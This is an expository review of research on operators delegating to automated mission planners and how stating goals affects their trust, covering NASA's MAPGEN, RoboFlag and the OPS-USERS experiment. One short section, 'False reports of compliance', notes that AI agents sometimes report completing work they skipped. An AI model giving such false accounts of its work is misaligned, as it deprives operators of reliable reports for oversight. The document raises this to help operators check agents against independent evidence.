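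NASA operators used a planner called MAPGEN to schedule the work of two Mars rovers. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues write that it would have been useful if MAPGEN could answer questions such as what to drop so that the rover could drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit into the plan when the whole panorama would not. They also suggest showing operators several plans that differ in important ways, so that they can see what is possible before they choose.

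A query may help operators find out what they want by showing them what they would have to give up to get it. They must then state it in one of the other ways, because the query itself gives the planner no information about what they want.

### Instructions in plain language

Operators can type instructions in ordinary words to an AI agent, which is a system built on a large language model that plans and carries out steps with software tools. An operator might write "search the coast first, but don't risk the boat". This takes a few seconds and needs no training on an interface, and the operator can mention things that no designer thought of, such as fog.

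The instruction is also vague in ways that a menu would not allow. "First" could mean that the vehicles must finish the coast before they do anything else, or only that they should start there. "Don't risk the boat" can't mean no risk at all, since that would keep the boat in port. The agent has to choose an interpretation, and if it neither asks the operator nor shows its choice, the operator can learn it only from the plan, if at all. The agent could turn the instruction into explicit limits and weights and show them to the operator before it plans. The operator would then have to check them, which would take some of the time saved by using plain language.

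### Effort, precision and what goes unsaid

No practical instruction covers everything. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that complete instructions would amount to a computer program, whose author has to foresee every contingency. People can give each other incomplete instructions because they share assumptions, which Miller calls a "backplane". For example, the captain of an American football team doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might well help a play succeed.

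Many unmanned aircraft have some assumptions of this kind built in. They return to a set point if they lose the control signal, and alert the operator when fuel runs low. Miller wants planners to check instructions against such rules, so that an operator who calls a play that would use up the fuel reserve gets a warning before the aircraft leave. Miller also argues that delegation helps operators judge accurately how much to trust the automation, because it makes the goals explicit, but concedes that unstated assumptions will still cause surprises.

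The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Effort for the operator | Precision | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low | High for the result, none for the method | Which means and costs are acceptable |
| Play called by name | Low, once someone has written the play | Moderate | Why the operator wants it |
| Detailed plan | High | High for the method | When to abandon it |
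| Things to avoid or include | Moderate, and rises with each one | High | Which to give up if they conflict |
| Weights | Low to set, high to set well | Exact for the planner, hard for the operator to predict | Anything the planner doesn't measure |
| What-if queries | Rises with each question | High, because the operator sees actual plans | Options the operator doesn't think to ask about |
| Plain language | Low | Varies with the wording | How to settle vague words |

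The low-effort methods save time by leaving more decisions to the planner or its designers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often they decide as the operator would have, which is hard to know in advance. But giving operators more control can add to their work. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe a trade-off between automation that changes its own level of involvement, which can surprise operators, and automation that leaves the choice to operators, which gives them more to do.

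### The RoboFlag experiments

When Miller described Playbook in 2005, nobody had yet rigorously tested whether it improved performance. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues then tried a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag (*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, 2005). Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

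In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. The delegation interface raised the rate of successful missions and shortened the time they took. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the instructions could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results than the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight robots.

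Participants with eight robots plausibly had no time to use the extra options, which would explain the last result. That would be a problem for delegation, since operators with many vehicles most need help. Parasuraman, one of the researchers, later joined Barnes and Cosenzo in describing the RoboFlag evidence as preliminary and calling for tests under high workload and stress.

The reported results cover performance and workload, not trust. Participants also gave the robots plays to carry out, rather than setting priorities for software that then chose a plan. The experiments are therefore good evidence that delegation can be useful, but only indirect evidence about telling a planner one's goals.

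### Mixing manual and automatic allocation

Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, tested something closer to a planner. Forty people worked in pairs to find 20 targets with six simulated aircraft after an imaginary disaster. One member of each pair assigned the aircraft and the other watched the camera feeds. Each pair flew four missions of up to ten minutes. In two, they assigned all the aircraft by hand. In the other two, an algorithm proposed where each aircraft should go, and the operator could change its proposals. With each method, they flew one mission with no dropouts and one in which three aircraft dropped out unexpectedly.

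The algorithm chose assignments by travel time, the priority of each task and the suitability of each aircraft. If the operator sent a particular aircraft to a particular task, the algorithm removed every other option for that aircraft and reassigned the other aircraft around that choice. In Miller's terms, this is an instruction to include something. Operators did this about five times per mission, compared with about 26 manual assignments per mission without the algorithm, so they left most of the decisions to it.

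Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that the mixed system lowered workload and improved performance when operators had to replan. Their numbers support this only in part:

- Pairs found no more targets with the algorithm than without it.
- In missions with drop-outs, they made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with the algorithm. They also clicked less in missions without drop-outs.
- In missions with drop-outs, they completed 5.9 tasks on average with the algorithm and 2.6 without. But results varied widely between pairs, and the difference was statistically significant only for tasks that sent an aircraft to a single point.
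- Operators rated their workload at 35.2 with the algorithm and 28.9 without it when nothing went wrong. When aircraft dropped out, the ratings were 29.9 and 31.0.

The workload figures could mean that the algorithm adds to operators' workload when there are no drop-outs and reduces it when there are. But the fall from 35.2 to 29.9 may be partly because operators were getting used to the algorithm. Although half of the pairs began with the algorithm and half without, the mission without drop-outs always came first with each method. Even if practice had no effect, the benefit during drop-outs is only about one point.

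In interviews, one participant complained that the algorithm "does not know what tasks we want to prioritise", and another wanted to tell it in advance what to do if a particular aircraft dropped out. The algorithm could take priorities into account, but the planning options the researchers describe were for creating tasks, assigning aircraft and adjusting routes. When operators disagreed with a proposal and changed one assignment, the software rearranged the others, sometimes in ways they disliked and had to change too.

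Some operators expressed a priority without a control for it by sending two aircraft to an important area in case one dropped out. Ramchurn and colleagues take this as a reason not to build every priority and contingency into the algorithm, since operators can combine simple controls into their own tactics. That seems right for a ten-minute mission with six aircraft. It is less convincing for larger missions, because marking an area as important this way takes a spare aircraft away from other work.

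### What Mars rover operators could not say

Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that MAPGEN served, landed on Mars in January 2004. The operations team had 19.5 hours to turn each day's data into commands for the next day. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, to avoid wasting its time or energy. An operator then used MAPGEN to decide which observations to include and when, within the rover's power limits and safety rules.

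Operators could ask MAPGEN to plan everything, to add a few selected observations to an existing plan, or to place one activity near a chosen time. Planning everything at once worked well by the planner's own measure and came close to the largest possible number of observations. Operators rarely used this option because they had to defend each plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, and plans made in one go were hard to explain. These plans also tended to be worse on preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators mostly added a few observations at a time instead, which gave similar results and let them understand and adjust the plan as it grew.

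According to Bresina and colleagues, the underlying problem was that scientists could give MAPGEN requirements but not preferences. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. They could also require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close to 12:00 as possible, so MAPGEN could not rank a reading at noon above one at 14:55.

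MAPGEN's operators had two limited ways to express their preferences. They could arrange activities roughly by hand, because MAPGEN was designed to keep later versions of the plan close to that arrangement. They could also tighten a requirement step by step until the planner could no longer meet it, then relax it slightly, but this took too long for daily use.

The NASA team later extended the tool scientists used to enter requirements so that it accepted preferences about times and spacing. These preferences then had to be combined. For example, one schedule might satisfy two scientists' preferences to degrees of 0.9 and 0.3, while another satisfies both to a degree of 0.5. Adding the scores favors the first schedule, 1.2 to 1.0, but judging each schedule by its least satisfied preference favors the second. Bresina and colleagues list both rules among four that their methods could handle.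 Choosing between the rules is itself a choice of goal, so a designer who makes it alone decides which scientists' work takes priority.

MAPGEN also shows how hard it can be to report failure, which Miller's scheme requires for every kind of instruction except a policy. When the planner could not fit in an activity, it could list the conflicting constraints. During planning, that list might contain hundreds of items, many caused by the planner's own earlier decisions about order. Operators under time pressure had no use for it, and only the developers consulted it while building plans. The team worked on ways to group related constraints, which typically cut the lists to about a tenth of their length.

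### How rover teams pass on intent

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, studied how people on two later rover missions, Curiosity and Perseverance, told each other what they wanted. The researchers interviewed ten scientists, engineers and coordinators for about ten hours in total to learn how operators might instruct future spacecraft that make more decisions on board.

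The interviews showed that go-betweens did a great deal of work. The researchers identified 14 functions, and the largest group, with 40% of the quotations, was about connecting scientists and engineers. An "intent translator" explains to engineers what the scientists are trying to learn, so the engineers can work out the steps. Others keep track of why the team made earlier decisions, explain the trade-offs of each option, or propose compromises before an argument starts. The missions created specific jobs for some of this work months after operations began, when the need became clear.

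The interviews give reason to doubt an assumption behind most planning software, that operators know their goals before they start. Scientists on these missions began with rough ideas of what they might observe and what resources they would have. They refined their intentions as new data arrived, as engineers worked out what was feasible, and as they compared possible plans. Ten interviews, nine of them with staff of the same laboratory, can't show how common each function is elsewhere.

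An interface that asks for goals only once, at the start, would therefore record an early version of them. Chan and colleagues want planners to ask for intent in a way that allows for this revision. That will be harder with a spacecraft that makes its own decisions, because operators won't be able to step in when conditions change. They will have to say in advance what they would want in many situations, most of which will never occur.

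## Why might stating goals lead an operator to trust the planner?

In a 2004 conference paper, *Developing Mixed-Initiative Interaction with Intelligent Systems*, Hanson, Roth, Hopkins and Mancuso proposed letting operators tell the planner their goals. According to Clare and colleagues' summary of the paper, Hanson's team expected this to increase trust and produce plans closer to what operators wanted.

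The summary doesn't explain how these two benefits are connected. Operators might trust the planner more because its plans are better, because they can now judge it, because they have learned how it works, or because they like having a say. The reason matters to designers. If only better plans build trust, a designer could get the same result by choosing better weights. If having a say is enough, a control that does nothing would raise trust just as much, and operators would have no good reason for their extra trust.

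### Better plans by the operator's standard

The simplest explanation is that stating goals brings the planner's goals closer to the operator's. More of the planner's schedules then succeed by the operator's own standard, and trust grows with those successes, as in Bhat and colleagues' model.

If this is right, trust should rise only among operators whose goals differed from the planner's to begin with. The difference also has to be large enough to change the plan. Take the earlier example of plan A (60% coverage, 40% tracking) and plan B (30% and 90%), where the designers' weights of 0.8 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking favour A. This is what happens when operators can enter their own weights, which also add up to 1:

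| Operator's weight on coverage | Plan with the designers' weights | Plan with the operator's weights | Gain by the operator's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | A | 0 |
| 0.7 | A | A | 0 |
| 0.5 | A | B | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | A | B | 0.34 |

The planner switches to B only when the weight on coverage falls below 0.625. An operator who would set the weight at 0.7 disagrees with the designers but still gets the same plan. Researchers could ask operators for their priorities before the experiment and work out whose plans those priorities would change. If trust rises just as much among the operators whose plans stay the same, better plans can't explain the increase.

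An operator could give a planner the right goals and still have good reason to reject its plan. Ryan (2013) describes a planner for flight deck operations in which the operator sets the goals and constraints, and an optimisation algorithm proposes a schedule. In a set of test scenarios, the rules of thumb that expert users follow often did better than the algorithm.

For a better plan to raise trust, operators also have to see why it is better. Otherwise it may do nothing for their trust, or even reduce it. Clare and colleagues report that trust in their planner fell when its final plans didn't seem logical to the operator, regardless of their quality. This finding seems to rest on participants' written comments, since the survey had no question about trust. One participant complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles were "seemingly idle".

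### A standard for judging the planner

Miller argues that a stated goal gives the operator a standard for judging the planner. An operator who doesn't know the planner's goals can't tell whether a poor route is a failure or the result of optimizing for something else. Once the operator has stated a goal, they can see that the planner missed it and try to find out why. The planner may not have received the instruction, may have interpreted it differently, or may have been unable to do the task.

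Miller compares delegation to a contract, under which a subordinate who stays within the instructions isn't to blame for the result. Bad instructions are the supervisor's fault and shouldn't reduce their trust in the subordinate. Over time, the supervisor also learns which subordinates can handle which tasks.

Stated goals can also help supervisors decide what to watch. Miller gives the example of a senior anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. The anaesthetist reviews their plans at the start and gets periodic updates, but stops other work only for significant departures from the plan. An operator with four vehicles could similarly check a vehicle closely only when it departs from its instructions.

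This explanation predicts that stating goals makes operators' trust more accurate, which may mean lowering it. Suppose one planner keeps to the operator's limits in 95% of its plans and another does so in 60%. Operators who never stated any limits might give both planners a trust rating of 70 out of 100. After stating their limits and seeing the results, they might give the better planner 85 and the worse one 45. Average trust would fall from 70 to 65, but operators would now trust the better planner more than the worse one. Researchers who tested only the better planner would see trust rise by 15 points and could easily conclude that stating goals builds trust in general.

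The standard's usefulness depends on the kind of instruction. If an operator tells the planner to keep the boat out of the fog, a route through the fog is clearly a failure. Weights don't define what counts as a failure, so experiments in which operators only set weights are a poor test of Miller's argument.

Operators may also be too quick to blame themselves when a planner fails. Vaccaro and colleagues, in *The illusion of control* (2018), studied people who used settings to adjust a social media feed. When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often took responsibility, even if the settings worked at random. Operators who did the same with a planner would excuse its failures and keep trusting it when they should trust it less.

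### Obeying and still surprising

Miller concedes that this account of delegation is "a bit too rosy", because a planner that lacks the operator's unstated assumptions can follow an instruction exactly and still do something the operator did not want.

In the four-vehicle simulation, for example, when operators gave high priority to area coverage, the vehicles ignored any search tasks the operators had created and stopped tracking the targets they had found. This freed them to explore new areas, as the operators had asked. But a person told to concentrate on searching might well have kept watch on a hostile target, or at least asked before leaving it. Operators who still wanted the targets tracked had to say so, which they couldn't do if their controls allowed only one priority at a time.

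The designers anticipated that the planner might unpleasantly surprise operators by planning attacks without their permission. To prevent this, they gave destroying hostile targets a weight of 0 when the operator switched that priority off, whereas other priorities kept a small weight. A human subordinate would probably have assumed that attacks needed permission.

Shared assumptions can also help when an instruction fails. In Miller's example, a quarterback who can't get off the long pass the team called may run with the ball instead, knowing that the purpose was to gain ground. Oil refineries and nuclear power plants have a simpler version of this, with fail-safe behaviours that operate underneath the controller's commands.

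Stating goals therefore gives operators only part of what they need to judge how far to trust a planner. They still have to learn, from experience or from an explanation, which assumptions the planner uses when they leave something unstated. Seeing the planner follow twenty instructions correctly may even mislead operators into not checking the next one, for which the planner lacks an important assumption.

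### False reports of compliance

Miller's argument also assumes that machines, "to date at least", never intentionally mislead a supervisor by pretending to follow instructions while pursuing aims of their own, as people can. If that is true, operators who have given an instruction need only worry about whether the machine understood it and can carry it out.

The premise is reasonable for a planner that ranks schedules by a weighted sum, since it has no aims apart from the formula, but an operator can still misread its figures. In the four-vehicle simulation, the tracking score counted the targets that a schedule assigned to vehicles, so a schedule could get the full tracking score before any vehicle had reached its target. An operator who took that score as proof that vehicles were tracking their targets would trust the planner too much.

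The premise is much weaker for AI agents, which write their own accounts of what they have done. Agents sometimes report finishing work they skipped. For example, an agent told to search the coast before the harbour might report that it did so when it hadn't. Whether this is intentional is debatable, but it misleads the operator either way. To judge such an agent against a stated goal, the operator needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the vehicles' position records.

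### Learning how the planner responds

Operators who can change a goal and watch the plan change can learn how the planner works. In the four-vehicle simulation, giving priority to fuel efficiency made the vehicles travel more slowly, so they burned less fuel and returned to base less often but took longer to reach their destinations. An operator could discover this trade-off by trying the setting once, without knowing anything about the algorithm. Clare and colleagues argue that adjustable priorities make a planner more transparent in this way. In Lee and See's terms, the operator gains a basis for trust in the planner's process.

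What operators learn won't always increase their trust. An operator who finds out that the coverage setting abandons known targets has good reason to be careful with it. One participant who could select any combination of priorities still felt that much of the planner's decision-making was hidden, and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". This participant had apparently learned to get results from the planner without coming to trust its decisions.

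Operators may also have too little time in a short mission to learn much about the planner. Five priorities that are each on or off give 32 combinations, and the plan also depends on the changing positions of the vehicles and targets. An operator who switches a priority and sees a new route therefore can't be sure what caused it. Operators would learn more from a what-if query that changed one priority and kept everything else the same.

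If learning is the reason for greater trust, operators should get better at predicting what the planner will do. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment that measures this ability, which a trust questionnaire does not. Participants say where they would send an unmanned aircraft, where they think it will go, and whether they think it will succeed there. They can then let it decide or give up three points to control it themselves. After seeing the outcome, they rate its ability to find targets, its tendency to choose riskier options, and their overall trust in it, each from 0 to 100.

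The same questions could help researchers separate learning from goal alignment. Operators who have learned how the aircraft behaves should predict better where it will go. If the aircraft's goals have moved closer to the operators' goals, it should more often go where they would have sent it. Learning can occur without alignment, since an operator may predict very accurately that an aircraft will go to the wrong place, and would then be right not to trust it.

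Researchers would also need a comparison group that saw the same changes in priorities and the same plans but didn't choose the priorities. If this group predicted the plans equally well, a demonstration would be enough, and operators wouldn't need to state their own goals.

### The reassurance of having a say

Operators might trust a planner more just because they have had a say, whether or not it changed anything. Fairness researchers have found a similar "voice effect", in which people consider a procedure fairer when they can express their views. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) distinguishes between instrumental reasons for this, where people value a say because it may affect the outcome, and non-instrumental reasons, where they value it for reasons apart from the outcome.

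Only the non-instrumental value of having a say could raise the trust of an operator who knew that the plan would stay the same. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* looked for both instrumental and non-instrumental value in a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting. Having a say made the process seem fairer through the control it gave workers, but the survey didn't confirm that expressing a view had value in itself. A survey of that size could miss a small effect, and judging a process to be fair is different from trusting a machine.

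Researchers can test the idea more directly by giving people a control that does nothing useful. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues) found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not they worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gain from a non-working slider was about one point on a seven-point scale.

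Hsu and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, in which 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that selected them at random. A third group had a button that swapped the first two threads in the feed, and the rest had no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, equivalent to only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between people with the working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no control. The effect of the random slider was therefore even smaller.

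Having a slider on the screen made little difference to people who didn't use it. Those who used one, working or not, probably felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied. With the non-working slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, and only 28% of those with the non-working one did. Those who used it may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't adjust for.

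Choosing alone doesn't seem to be especially reassuring. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with equal chances, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the options differed. Operators normally have good reason to believe that a planner's settings matter, so even a broken setting might reassure them. But the reassurance would come from that belief, and the choice itself would probably add little.

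None of these studies measured trust in a planner, and a bad minute on social media does little harm. Operators responsible for an armed aircraft might notice a useless control sooner, or they might be more eager to feel in control. The evidence suggests that reassurance has a small effect at most. If it does raise trust when the plans are no better, operators will be more likely to over-rely on the planner.

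### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be correct. Any of them could produce higher trust scores among operators who can state goals than among operators who can't, so an experiment that compares only those two groups can't separate them. Researchers could learn more by changing the planner or the control. If each explanation were the only one at work, the results should look roughly like this:

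| Why stating goals might build trust | The planner already shares the operator's goals | The control secretly does nothing | The planner often breaks stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plans are better | Trust stays the same | Trust stays the same | Trust rises little, if at all |
| The operator can judge the planner | Trust rises if the operator sees that the plans meet the goals | Trust falls if the plans visibly miss the goals | Trust falls |
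| The operator learns how the planner works | Predictions improve, and trust may rise or fall | Predictions don't improve | Predictions improve only if the failures follow a pattern |
| The operator likes having a say | Trust rises | Trust rises | Trust rises, at least at first |

Stating goals might also affect the operator's own work. Clare and colleagues found that operators performed better in missions where their orders changed every five minutes, but could not tell whether the new orders helped by giving useful guidance or by reminding operators of their goals. A panel of priorities could remind operators in the same way. An operator who has to choose between searching and tracking may think harder about which matters more, and then do the tasks that the planner leaves to people better. Researchers could test this by asking another group to write their priorities on a form that the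 planner never receives. If that group's results improved as much, the planner's response to the stated goals would not be the cause.

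## What happened when operators could change the planner's objective function?

Forest and colleagues (2007) found that operators who could set the weights in a planner's objective function trusted its plans more but didn't produce better ones. As Clare and colleagues describe the experiment, six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft against targets whose values and risks they knew in advance. Some versions of the interface had sliders for weighting five quantities: total target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise time.

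Measured by value and time, the best plans came from an interface that did not let operators change the weights. But participants gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control. They found adjusting the weights more intuitive and trusted the planner's solution more. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had judged plans by more than value and time.

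This makes the poorer scores harder to interpret. Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points in 60 minutes, and a safer plan destroys targets worth 90 points in 65 minutes at half the risk. An operator who cares about risk and has a slider for it may well choose the safer plan and do worse on both official measures. The slider would have moved the planner's objective function towards the operator's priorities and away from those of the commander who wrote the instructions. The researchers would have had to score each plan by the operator's own priorities to find out whether the sliders helped operators get what they wanted.

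Clare and colleagues take the ratings from a master's thesis by Thomer (2007), who wanted operators' trust to be better calibrated, not just higher. Thomer designed the algorithm, displays and controls together with trust in mind and found that this approach had a significant effect on trust, so the effect can't be credited to adjustable weights alone. Thomer also concluded that operators needed more information about the planner to calibrate their trust properly.

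Bruni and Cummings tried a similar control on a different task, matching cruise missiles to planned missions. Operators could choose and rank the criteria that set the weights, then correct the solution by hand. They performed no better than with a more manual method, but needed significantly fewer steps. In both experiments, people had minutes to plan and the situation did not change while they worked.

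### The four-vehicle experiment

Clare and colleagues used a simulation called OPS-USERS to study what happened when operators under time pressure could change the planner's objective function. When earlier participants had used the simulation with a fixed objective function, about 35% were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

In the new experiment, 30 people each flew two 20-minute missions with the four vehicles described earlier. They were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Ten people used each version of the planner:

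- The fixed group had the original objective function and could not change it.
- The one-priority group chose one quantity at a time with radio buttons.
- The free-combination group ticked any set of quantities with check boxes.

The main screen showed a map of the vehicles, known targets and search tasks. A chat window carried orders, intelligence and questions from a simulated command centre. On a second screen, operators compared the current schedule with the planner's proposal and an editable working copy. For each schedule, a diagram showed the area the vehicles would search and the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. Operators could drag an unassigned task into the working copy to see whether the planner could fit it in.

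The two groups with adjustable planners also had a panel on this screen with five quantities: area coverage, search tasks created by the operator, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets and fuel efficiency. Clare and colleagues used on/off settings for these quantities instead of numbers because people who adjust a number from a starting value often stay too close to it.

Once an operator accepted a schedule, the central planner sent the vehicles a prioritised list of tasks, which they divided among themselves in a kind of auction. Each vehicle chose the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and bid the amount that each would add. If tracking a boat would add 0.6 to one aircraft's score and 0.4 to another's, the first aircraft got the task because its bid was higher. The vehicles repeated the process until no two of them claimed the same task. Since they could do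 this without the control station, they could carry on when their link to it was weak.

Under this arrangement, operators could use the weights to influence which tasks the vehicles took on, but could never assign a task to a particular vehicle. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Clare (2010) reports that 53% of participants wrote that they wanted to do this. They disagreed with some of the planner's assignments, possibly because they hadn't noticed that a vehicle was slow or would soon need fuel.

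### Orders that the controls could not fully express

In one mission, the orders stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

| Time | Top priority | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cover as much area as possible | Tracking is a low priority. Destroy no hostile targets |
| 5 minutes | Carry out search tasks in the south-east and south-west | Then track known targets. Destroy no hostile targets |
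| 10 minutes | Track all targets closely | Then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets |
| 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets | None |

Neither control could express all of these orders. At 10 minutes, an operator in the one-priority group could select tracking but would have to leave out fuel and hostile targets. An operator in the free-combination group could select all three, but the planner would weight them equally even though the orders ranked them.

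Equal weights may also have puzzled some operators. Three of the 20 people with adjustable planners said the planner seemed to favour some of the selected priorities over others. Clare suggests that the planner's performance or design may have been at fault. But a weighted sum can produce this effect even when it works correctly, as in the earlier example where tracking determined the result. An operator who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the planner is not following instructions.

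### Mission performance

Operators with adjustable planners did not perform significantly better overall. These are the group averages from the thesis:

| Measure and type of orders | Fixed | One priority | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, constant orders | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Area covered, changing orders | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
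| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time targets were tracked, constant orders | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time targets were tracked, changing orders | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Hostile targets destroyed out of 5, constant orders | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hostile targets destroyed out of 5, changing orders | Not compared | 3.2 | 3.9 |

With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Under constant orders, the fixed group found 15 percentage points fewer targets than the one-priority group, more than the standard deviation within either group (11.4 and 9.5 points). Under changing orders the fixed group caught up, and Clare compared the groups across both missions together. One gap picked out of a table afterwards is weak evidence, but the results don't show that adjustable weights have no effect on performance.

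The fixed group improved far more than the others when orders changed, going from 72% of targets found to 90%. Its members could not pass the new orders on to the planner, so their improvement must have come from their own work, such as creating better search tasks, or from differences between the two missions, which Clare had tried to make equally difficult.

One cell in the table is empty because of a fault in the design. The fixed planner kept proposing attacks while the orders forbade them, and all ten operators in that group had to cancel at least one. Cancelling an attack relabelled the hostile target as "unknown", and many operators never changed the label back when attacks became legal. Clare therefore left the group's figures for destroyed targets out of the comparison.

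### Frequent changes and forbidden attacks

The one-priority group found an average of 7.0 targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, compared with 5.8 in the fixed group and 5.9 in the free-combination group. Clare and colleagues think that choosing a single objective kept the planner and the operator focused on the search. But the free-combination group could have had the same objective function by ticking only area coverage. If the difference between the two adjustable groups isn't due to chance, it probably comes from which objectives the operators ticked. The groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered during those five minutes.

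Operators in the one-priority group changed the objective function 28.3 times per mission on average, or about once every 42 seconds. The free-combination group changed it 12.4 times, or about once every 97 seconds. Clare and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-priority restriction, since operators who wanted to balance several aims had to keep switching between them. Four of the ten people in the one-priority group complained about this in writing.

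Three operators, all in the one-priority group, destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes of the mission with changing orders, when attacks were forbidden. If the interface had made no difference, the chance of all three being in that group would be about 3%, and the chance of all three being in the same group, whichever group that was, would be about 9%. This suggests that the interface may have contributed, but three cases are too few to establish a cause.

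Clare and colleagues suggest that frequent switching gave operators more opportunities for error. The adjustable planners assigned attacks only when the operator had selected destroying hostile targets, and the operator still had to approve each launch. An operator who broke the rule must therefore have told the planner to plan attacks and then approved one. The planner did what the operator asked, so matching its objective function more closely to the operator's settings would not have prevented the mistake.

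Changing the objective more often does not seem to have improved the search. Clare used a linear regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to find what predicted how much area an operator covered. Each extra change to the objective function was associated with 1.2 percentage points more coverage, but an average of one more change per visit to the schedule screen was associated with 38.2 points less.

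These figures are compatible because the two factors are closely connected. An operator who visits the screen 32 times and makes one more change per visit makes 32 more changes in total. By Clare's estimates, the two effects would add 38.4 points and subtract 38.2, for a net gain of 0.2. The group averages imply about 30 visits per mission, so 32 is realistic. The small net effect agrees with Clare's later modelling work, which found no evidence that changes to the objective function affected coverage.

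### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Clare and colleagues measured it by sending participants questions about the mission through the chat window and by checking whether participants used intelligence reports to correct the labels of unknown targets.

| Measure and type of orders | Fixed | One priority | Free combination |
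|---|---|---|---|
| Chat questions answered correctly, constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Chat questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, constant orders | 40.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, changing orders | 46.7% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

The free-combination group did best on both measures. On the chat questions, Clare's thesis gives a p-value of 0.013 for its difference from the fixed group and 0.057 for its difference from the one-priority group. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.) The article by Clare and colleagues lists the two values in the opposite order but calls the difference from the one-priority group marginal, which agrees with the thesis.

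The chat accuracy percentages come from very few answers. The mission with changing orders had two chat questions, so each group of ten gave 20 answers. The free-combination group got one wrong, the one-priority group got three wrong, and the fixed group got six wrong. A few lucky guesses could have changed the result considerably.

The faulty cancel button may have lowered the fixed group's relabelling scores by filling their screens with extra "unknown" targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group also did poorly under constant orders, which allowed attacks throughout. Clare and colleagues think operators who manage the planner's goals pay closer attention to the mission. This is plausible, because an operator has to notice a change in the orders or the situation before deciding which boxes to tick.

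Letting operators change the objective function did not noticeably increase their workload. The groups spent about the same share of the mission actively working and about the same time on the schedule screen, and they rated themselves about equally busy. Response times to the chat questions suggested that people with adjustable planners had more attention to spare. Almost four minutes into the mission with changing orders, the fixed group took 22 seconds on average to respond, and the other groups took about 9 seconds. Near the end, the averages were 11.5 seconds for the fixed group, 10.2 for the one-priority group and 6.2 for the free-combination group.

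The fixed group's early delay may have come from having to dismiss the planner's unwanted attack proposals. That explanation wouldn't account for the difference near the end of the mission, when the orders called for attacks. Under constant orders, the groups' response times did not differ significantly.

### Higher confidence, but no more satisfaction with the plans

On the five-point surveys after each mission, the free-combination group rated its confidence and performance highest:

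| Rating and type of orders | Fixed | One priority | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, constant orders | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Confidence, changing orders | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Own performance, constant orders | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Own performance, changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Operators who could choose only one priority did not give significantly higher ratings than the fixed group. If having a say were enough to raise people's confidence, even this limited control should have raised it somewhat. Perhaps it did, and the frustration of choosing only one priority cancelled out the gain.

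Clare and colleagues see the confidence ratings as a sign that adjustable objectives can help build trust, but the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the planner's plans (p = 0.254). The ratings may also have had little to do with the planner. In the survey after their practice mission, participants rated how confident they were "about the plans you created". If the later surveys used the same wording, the free-combination group was reporting more confidence in plans it saw partly as its own work.

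Not everyone in the free-combination group trusted the planner, despite the group's high confidence ratings. The participant who felt the need to "trick" it was in this group and also complained that it "makes some obviously poor decisions".

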